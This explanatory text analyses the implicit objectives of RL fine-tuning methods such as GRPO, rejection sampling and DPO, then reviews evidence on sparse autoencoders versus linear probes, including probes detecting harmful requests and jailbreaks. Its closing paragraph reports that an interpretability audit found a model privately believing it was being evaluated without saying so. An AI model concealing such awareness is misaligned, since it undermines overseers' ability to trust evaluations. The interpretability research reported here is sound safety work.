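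REINFORCE weights each answer's score term by its reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the wrong answers and averages the score terms of the right ones, so each right answer gets a weight of $M$, the number of sampled answers, divided by the number of right answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is right, its weight is 1 under REINFORCE, 4 under rejection sampling and 1.73 under GRPO. The wrong answers get 0, 0 and −0.58, respectively.

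### From weights to an objective

The proof follows a single answer $y$ and counts the right answers among the other $M-1$. Call this count $S$. Once $S$ is known, the weight of $y$ can take only two values, $b_S$ if $y$ is right and $a_S$ if it is wrong. Averaging over the possible answers gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, Z \, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y Z \, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b_S \nabla p + a_S \nabla (1-p) = (b_S - a_S)\nabla p$$

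The first equality holds because $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. The second sorts the answers into right and wrong ones, whose probabilities add up to $p$ and $1-p$. The other answers are independent of $y$, so we can then average over $S$, which has a binomial distribution. The expected update is $w(p)\nabla p$, with

$$w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{M-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{M-1-s}$$

By the chain rule, this expected update is the gradient of a function $h(p)$ whose derivative is $w(p)$, so each method performs gradient ascent on $h(p)$ in expectation. If right answers always get larger weights than wrong ones, $h$ is increasing.

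For REINFORCE, $b_s - a_s = 1$, so $w(p) = 1$ and the objective is $p$ itself. For rejection sampling, the sum simplifies to

$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^M}{p}$$

which approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$, as $M$ grows. For GRPO with large groups, the mean reward approaches $p$ and the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The difference between the weights of right and wrong answers is then

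$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} + \frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

Conversely, someone who wants to optimize a particular smooth function $h$ can set $b_s - a_s$ to $h'(s/(M-1))$, and the objective approaches $h$ as the groups grow.

### Which prompts each method favours

The table gives $w(p)$, the value each method places on a small gain in the probability of a correct answer.

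| Method | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, many answers | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, many answers | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

REINFORCE gives equal weight to a one-percentage-point gain in success rate on every prompt. Rejection sampling gives more weight to gains on hard prompts. GRPO gives more weight to gains on hard and nearly solved prompts than on those in between.

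*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as favouring prompts of medium difficulty, because the total size of the weights in a group is largest when half the answers are right. This is compatible with the earlier description. If each prompt had its own parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, then $\nabla p$ would be $p(1-p)$. With large groups, GRPO's average step would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 when $p$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and REINFORCE's would be 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. Both methods take their largest steps on medium prompts, but REINFORCE concentrates on them more.

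This reweighting is weaker when there are fewer answers per prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated its size for 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved each one. They calculated the share of the total update that goes to very hard and very easy problems, those solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers to such problems, and these groups provide no training signal for GRPO. For example, if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer.

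With two or three answers per prompt, the reweighting disappears. The formula for $w(p)$ gives a constant, 1 for two answers and $\sqrt{2}$ for three, so GRPO has the same expected update as REINFORCE up to a constant factor. The $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ objective describes GRPO only with larger groups.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that every update uses answers sampled from the current policy. But developers often make several updates on one batch. After the first update, the answers come from an older policy, so averaging over them no longer gives $\nabla p$ exactly. GRPO partly corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio. Bay and Yearick note that on the first update the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

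Nor does the proof include a KL penalty, under which the best policy need not answer every prompt correctly.

The original GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a right answer of 100 tokens gets ten times as much weight per token as one of 1,000 tokens. The weight now depends on length as well as correctness, so the step that collects all the right answers into $\nabla p$ fails.

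### When the objective changes the best policy

Davis and Recht compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between logistic and hinge loss, two standard losses for training classifiers. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, training with either loss produces such a boundary. Similarly, if there is only one prompt, increasing $p$ also increases $\log p$ and $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so all three objectives have the same optimum. They also share an optimum when the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly, because $p = 1$ on every prompt maximizes all three.

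The three objectives can have different optima when a model can't answer every prompt correctly, just as logistic and hinge loss can lead to different classifiers when the classes overlap. Suppose a model must divide its capacity between two equally common prompts. If it gives a share $s$ to the first, it answers the first correctly with probability $0.8s$ and the second with probability $0.2(1-s)$.

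| Objective | Best share $s$ | First prompt | Second prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (REINFORCE) | 1 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO, large groups) | 0.94 | 75% | 1% | 38% |
| $\log p$ (rejection sampling, many answers) | 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 25% |

A developer who cares about average accuracy would choose the first policy. One who wants at least occasional success on every prompt, perhaps to build on it later, might choose the third. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any function to $p$ itself and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

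Even when the objectives share an optimum, training may approach it at different speeds. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with a separate parameter for each, so every objective reached its maximum at $p = 1$. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Some of this gap may come from step size. In any group with both right and wrong answers, GRPO's update is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's, so it would progress faster at the same learning rate even without reweighting.

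### The link between GRPO and DPO

Suppose a group of $K$ answers contains $m$ right and $n$ wrong ones. The mean reward is $m/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/K$, so GRPO gives each right answer a weight of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong answer a weight of $-\sqrt{m/n}$. If $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average score terms of the right and wrong answers, the update is

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(m\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;\bar{s}_+ - n\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\;\bar{s}_-\right) = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

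In a group of eight answers, the factor in front is 0.33 when one is right, 0.5 when four are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same contrast with clipped probability ratios in place of score terms.

With two answers, one right and one wrong, GRPO's update is half the difference between their score terms. DPO's update on a preference pair is a positive multiple of the same difference, so both methods push in the same direction on that pair. This is precisely what Wu and colleagues mean when they claim that GRPO is "secretly" DPO.

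GRPO and DPO are linked, but they don't share an optimum. GRPO's multiplier for the pair is always one half, while DPO's shrinks as the gap $\rho$ grows. DPO has a finite optimum when people disagree about a pair, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty keeps making right answers more likely until the model gives no wrong ones.

With larger groups, the DPO and GRPO updates can differ even in direction. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO shares GRPO's pairwise direction and therefore takes less compute to train multi-step agents. But GRPO gives every right–wrong pair in a group equal weight, and DPO does not. If $\beta\rho$ is 0 for one pair and 3 for another, DPO weights the first about ten times as heavily. The combined updates are guaranteed to point in the same direction only when every pair has the same $\rho$, as at the start of training.

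### Training with two answers per prompt

Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it contrasts right answers with wrong ones, and that large groups mainly reduce noise. To test this, they trained three language models with group sizes of two and sixteen, making ten passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

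| Model and training data | Before training | 2 answers | 16 answers | Training hours, 2 and 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

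Wu and colleagues report that training with two answers retained 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, while using 12.5% of the generated answers and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure includes accuracy the models had before training. Counting only improvement over the untrained models in the table, two answers achieved about 94% of the gain from sixteen, and about 85% for the DeepSeek-distilled model. This is still a large reduction in generation and training time for a small loss in performance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the results when it describes two answers as matching sixteen.

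The comparison changes more than the group size. To keep 512 answers in each batch, Wu and colleagues used either 256 prompts with two answers each or 32 prompts with sixteen. The two-answer runs therefore made an eighth as many updates, with a learning rate eight times as high. Wu and colleagues also prove that two-answer GRPO lacks the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which they treat as a design choice whose benefit is an open question. Because this factor varies between prompts, omitting it changes the objective. Two-answer GRPO maximizes $p$, while sixteen-answer GRPO maximizes something closer to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

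In a supplementary test that isolates group size better, Wu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, so that groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 all had the same objective up to a constant factor. Training followed a similar trend at every size, which supports their view that large groups are not essential, at least on MATH.

Hard problems are the most likely exception. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and does not improve, ten passes with two answers each give a 64% chance of at least one right answer, while ten passes with sixteen answers each make one almost certain. Wu and colleagues point out that small groups have no disadvantage here when the total number of answers is equal, but the totals differed in the main experiment. In a longer run on MATH, they replaced groups whose answers were all right or all wrong with new samples, and two-answer GRPO then scored higher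 than sixteen-answer GRPO in less time.

### Process rewards and perplexity ratios

Sullivan and Koller proved an equality between GRPO and a step-by-step reward, which follows from a simple cancellation. Suppose three answers in a group of six are right, so right answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones −1. Three answers share an opening passage, and only one of them is right. The opening has the same score term in all three, so its total weight under GRPO is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. Sullivan and Koller give the opening the average reward of the answers that contain it, which is $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Normalizing this gives $(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2})/\tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and counting it three times gives −1 again.

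The equality explains why GRPO can discourage a passage that begins a right answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* criticizes GRPO for giving every token in an answer the same weight. The equality is consistent with that criticism, because the weights differ between steps only after we add them up over answers that share text.

A result about Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is closer to a change of notation. GSPO replaces GRPO's separate ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer:

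$$\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is $\pi(y \mid x)^{-1/|y|}$. Liu (2025) observes in *Rethinking GSPO* that GSPO's ratio therefore equals the old policy's perplexity divided by the new one's. This identity follows from the definitions. Liu also checked it over 1,140 training steps and found an average error below 0.05%, but this check tests only the code and its numerical precision.

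GSPO also trains on wrong answers, and making those less likely raises their perplexity, so Liu's conclusion that GSPO optimizes perplexity, the quantity that matters for language models, does not follow. Liu's prediction about noise is more informative because measurements could have contradicted it. If tokens vary independently, the variance of the log of GSPO's ratio should be inversely proportional to answer length. The measurements differed from this expected value by a factor of 3.1, which Liu attributes to correlations between tokens and to differences in length.

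### Whether the weighting matters in practice

Several experiments from 2026 compare weightings directly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation that GRPO uses. MaxRL's expected update equals that of the rejection-sampling rule above with one fewer answer per prompt, so it favours hard prompts. Davis and Recht had already made a similar observation about averaging over right answers, as the paper acknowledges. The comparisons used fresh samples for every update, so they come close to meeting the proof's conditions.

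The differences were largest for a transformer with 3 million parameters trained to solve mazes. MaxRL with 4 answers per maze beat a version of REINFORCE with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. On larger models, the gains were mostly in coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. After training on about 50,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had similar or better single-attempt accuracy with MaxRL than with GRPO. MaxRL also had higher coverage than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

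*F-GRPO* (2026), which gives less weight to prompts the model already answers well, shows a similar pattern on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was 38.6% with one attempt, compared with 37.4% for GRPO, and 60.5% with 32 attempts, compared with 56.2% for GRPO. Testing only single attempts would have missed most of the difference.

Favouring hard prompts does not always help. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH with GRPO and with versions of it that gave more weight to hard or easy prompts. The hard-focused version did best on AIME 2025, a difficult competition, while the easy-focused version had slightly higher single-attempt accuracy on two easier benchmarks. The easy-focused version also improved fastest early in training, but the hard-focused one did better later. The best weighting may change as the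 model improves, and a single fixed objective can't capture that change.

In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs that a compiler could verify, and compared dividing by the mean with dividing by the standard deviation. Neither was much better or consistently better than the other, although Yang describes these runs as exploratory and uncontrolled.

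## Comparing sparse autoencoders with linear probes

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it detects, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on unlabelled activations. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would recover the concepts a language model itself uses, and that classifiers built on those concepts would be more reliable than ones built on raw activations. Algebra only partly connects the two methods, so the argument against using SAEs as classifiers depends on experiments.

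### What each method computes

Let $x$ be a vector of $n$ activations. A linear probe computes the score $w \cdot x + b$, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, usually by logistic regression.

An SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a longer vector $z$ of feature activations, and a decoder, which uses $z$ to rebuild $x$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

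In the basic version, $f$ is a ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, which is often 16 to 64 times as large as $n$. Training minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term of the sparse autoencoder's loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant, which pushes most of them to zero. Neither term refers to human concepts. Researchers hope concepts will emerge anyway because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each a direction and using only a few at a time.

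The second term also shrinks the activations of features that stay active, so later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature activations for each input, BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

An SAE probe is a linear classifier on some of an SAE's features, with score $\sum_j v_j z_j + c$. It needs labels too, both to choose the features and to fit the weights $v_j$.

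### How far the reduction goes

A single ReLU feature computes $z_j = \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x + b_j)$. When it is active, it equals the score of a linear probe with the same weights and bias, so the two rank those inputs identically. The feature is zero on all other inputs, which the probe still ranks.

This difference can lower or raise AUC, the usual measure of ranking. AUC is the chance that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random other input, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe scores three examples of a concept at 3, 1 and −0.5, and three other inputs at −1, −2 and −3. The probe's AUC is 1. The SAE feature turns negative scores into zeros, so its AUC is 0.83. If the third example had scored −4 instead, the probe's AUC would be 0.67 and the feature's would still be 0.83.

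A probe on several SAE features can compute functions that a linear probe cannot. For example, suppose one feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and another computes $\text{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1)$. Their sum is positive when $x_1$ is above 1 or below −1, and zero in between. No linear probe on $x_1$ can score both extremes higher than the middle. An SAE probe is therefore a small nonlinear network whose first layer was trained without labels, and it is not a special case of a linear probe.

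SAE probes and linear probes can each learn functions that the other can't. A commenter on a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of the functions a linear probe can, because SAE features contain no information that the activations lack. This is true of the features, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a linear probe can't use all the information in the activations. Linear probes can also learn functions that SAE probes can't. When none of the selected features is active on a group of inputs, an SAE probe gives them all the same score, while a linear probe can still tell them apart.

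### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences or places in Manhattan. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and read its activations at the last token of each text. To build each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

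They asked whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already has good methods. The existing methods were logistic regression on the activations and four alternatives, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added.

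With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. Adding an option can lower test AUC because validation scores are noisy. With 1,024 examples, the validation set has only about 205, so a slightly worse probe can get the highest validation score by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a dictionary of meaningful concepts might keep a probe from fitting noise. They tried four:

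- With scarce data, they used as few as two training examples.
- With imbalanced classes, positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- With noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- With shifted inputs, they tested on altered texts, for example after translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

In the first two conditions, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. In the other two, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so validation scores were a poor basis for choosing a method. The researchers instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted inputs.

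In one task with a distribution shift, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on a French translation of the text. The feature responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one, so it represented something narrower than its label suggested.

The experimental design mostly avoids favouring either side. The researchers used test scores from the standard tasks to choose which SAEs to study, which slightly helps SAEs. Adding several SAE probes at once hurts them, because it raises the chance of selecting a bad probe due to noise in the validation scores. But logistic regression also had higher average test scores when the researchers compared the methods directly, without the selection procedure. They also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on a smaller model, and the slight improvement in newer designs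 was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a safety task in 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to ignore incidental patterns in the training data and so transfer better.

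SAE probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped but did not close the gap. The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find and remove misleading formatting cues from the training data, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

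Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed this conclusion about SAEs, arguing that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not give probes that generalize better. He argued that the experiment therefore tests whether classifiers that use few concepts generalize well. For example, if "harmful intent" is a blend of hundreds of the model's own concepts, a probe limited to five will miss part of it, even if all five are correct. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

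The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a developer who has labelled examples of harmful requests should start with a linear probe.

### A stronger baseline for long inputs

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text about biological weapons. Their probes used every token, and for each SAE feature they took the highest activation anywhere in the text (max-pooling).

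The baseline also max-pools each raw activation across tokens, which works poorly. If one token has activations of (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), max-pooling gives (3, 3), a vector that belongs to neither token. An SAE feature is more likely to have a meaning by itself, so its maximum is easier to interpret.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample of their tasks. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the SAE probe outperformed the other probe 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the SAE features raised this to 19.6%, but the SAE probe then had information from the whole text, while the other probe still used one token.

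They therefore built a baseline that could also read the whole text. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the attention-pooled probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

The learned vector $v$ measures evidence for the concept at each token, and the learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight. Suppose one token in a 100-token text is relevant, with $v \cdot x_t = 5$, and the others have $v \cdot x_t = 0$. A plain average would give a score of 0.05. If $q \cdot x_t$ is 8 for the relevant token and 0 for the rest, that token gets 97% of the weight and the score is 4.8.

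With this baseline available and both sides free to choose between pooled and last-token probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from an unequal comparison. However, the counts are small. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that results repeatedly looked promising for SAEs until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

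Differences in pooling may not explain every disagreement between studies. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They discuss another paper that found that SAE classifiers outperformed last-token baselines, and point out that both it and Kantamneni and colleagues' study examined pooling. No one could attribute the two studies' different conclusions to the baseline unless both used the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

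### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

An SAE that performs worse than a linear probe could still be valuable if its features correspond to the model's own concepts. Researchers usually support the claim that they do by testing how well the SAE reconstructs activations, whether people or language models can describe its features, whether single features detect known concepts, and whether changing features alters the model's answers as intended.

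Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAEs could pass these tests without learning meaningful features. They trained three baselines in which part of the SAE stays at or near random values:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random dictionary directions and trains only the encoder and biases.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each dictionary direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
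- The Frozen Encoder keeps random encoder weights and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The table shows average results over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and a perfect score is 1. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures, for example, whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating Paris with French.

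| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scores only 0.55 on editing. The interpretability and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scores 0.66 on probing.

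"Match" is also too strong for the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each measure, covering two SAE designs, three model layers and every version of the baselines. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 reconstruction tests, 21 of the probing tests and 20 of the editing tests. The remaining tests are weak evidence that the methods are equal, because they use only three runs of each SAE.

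The Frozen Decoder's probing score of 0.69 does not show that random features detect concepts almost as well as learned ones, because a probe reads the encoder's activations and the Frozen Decoder's encoder is fully trainable. The Frozen Encoder is a better test, since its features respond to random directions and only their thresholds are learned. It scores 0.138 above chance, which is 62% of the trained SAE's margin of 0.221. That is still high for random directions, and it supports Korznikov and colleagues' point that a dictionary with 73,728 features will contain some that track a given concept by luck.

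### How much the Soft-Frozen Decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the Soft-Frozen Decoder cannot have learned meaningful directions. Its dictionary directions lie in a 2,304-dimensional space, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. They calculate that the chance that a given concept's direction lies within the permitted range of at least one starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the baseline's success must come from combining nearly random directions efficiently.

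The calculation shows that the baseline can't represent a concept's direction exactly, but it can still come fairly close. Let $s$ be the starting direction and $c$ a concept's direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the dictionary direction to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,c$$

This also has length 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the concept is 0.6, roughly 29 times the typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore partly trained, and its good editing score is compatible with it having learned something about the model's concepts.

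Korznikov and colleagues also tested stricter limits, which help show how much this freedom matters. The second column of the table below gives the highest cosine a dictionary direction can reach with a concept at right angles to its starting direction. The last row is a Frozen Decoder with the same kind of random start as the others.

| Minimum cosine with start | Highest cosine with concept | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
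|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Editing gets worse as the limit tightens, and most of the loss comes when the directions can no longer move at all. This suggests that a little learning in the decoder is enough for most of the editing score. Probing hardly depends on the limit, as we would expect if it mainly reflects the encoder.

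The main warning still holds despite this objection. An SAE can reach a high editing score even when every dictionary direction is far from any concept, so a high score does not guarantee that the directions are right. On a later layer of the same model, the editing test barely separates the methods. The trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512, and the baselines score between 0.491 and 0.509.

### Recovering known features from synthetic data

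Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active per input. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

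When all true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

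Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, even when its size and sparsity are set correctly. But TopK succeeded, so this failure is not inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it strictly limits how many features can be active for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

They dismiss this success as an artefact of the synthetic data, because partly random versions of TopK score nearly as well as the trained version on real activations. This doesn't follow, because they had argued that tests on real activations can't show whether an SAE has found true features. A near-tie on those tests therefore can't show that TopK has failed to find them. TopK also recovered features best on a second synthetic benchmark, where the features are correlated.

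There are other reasons to doubt that TopK would do as well on a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment with 128 true features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between scores and features without using synthetic data. They trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with an SAE that had the same number of features and the same settings but was trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-feature probing scores were already close to those of the 500-million-token SAE. However, only 2% of the features in one BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens closely matched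 features in its 500-million-token counterpart. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two SAEs can therefore score similarly on standard benchmarks while containing mostly different features.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

All the probing experiments begin with a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Defenders of SAEs reply that SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using a well-tuned supervised probe for a known target and an SAE when a reusable set of features helps with discovery.

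Some of the evidence that SAEs can reveal unintended differences in datasets comes from studies that found them to be poor classifiers. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the SAE feature that best separated human-written from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and human-written ones with a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style.

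In another case, a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the labels on 25% of them.

Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find both problems. They ran the human-or-AI probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs were therefore not necessary for either discovery, although the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the simpler method. SAEs are also practical because public websites already describe many of their features, but these descriptions can be wrong. One feature detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but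 its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single SAE feature agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did. This supports SAEs less than it seems to, because the two classifiers had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

Marks makes a different case for SAEs, arguing that they can remove a known problem when the data to isolate it are missing. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They used SAE features to remove the gender information without any examples labelled by gender, which a linear probe for gender would have needed. Marks acknowledges that the demonstration is weaker because deleting gendered words also works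 well on this task, but argues that few other methods could work when the misleading cue is not a set of words.

SAEs have also helped find the causes of bad behaviour, as when the OpenAI team mentioned earlier compared a model's features before and after harmful fine-tuning. To judge such uses, we need to compare SAEs with the several other discovery methods that now exist. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like SAEs, this method needs no labels. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

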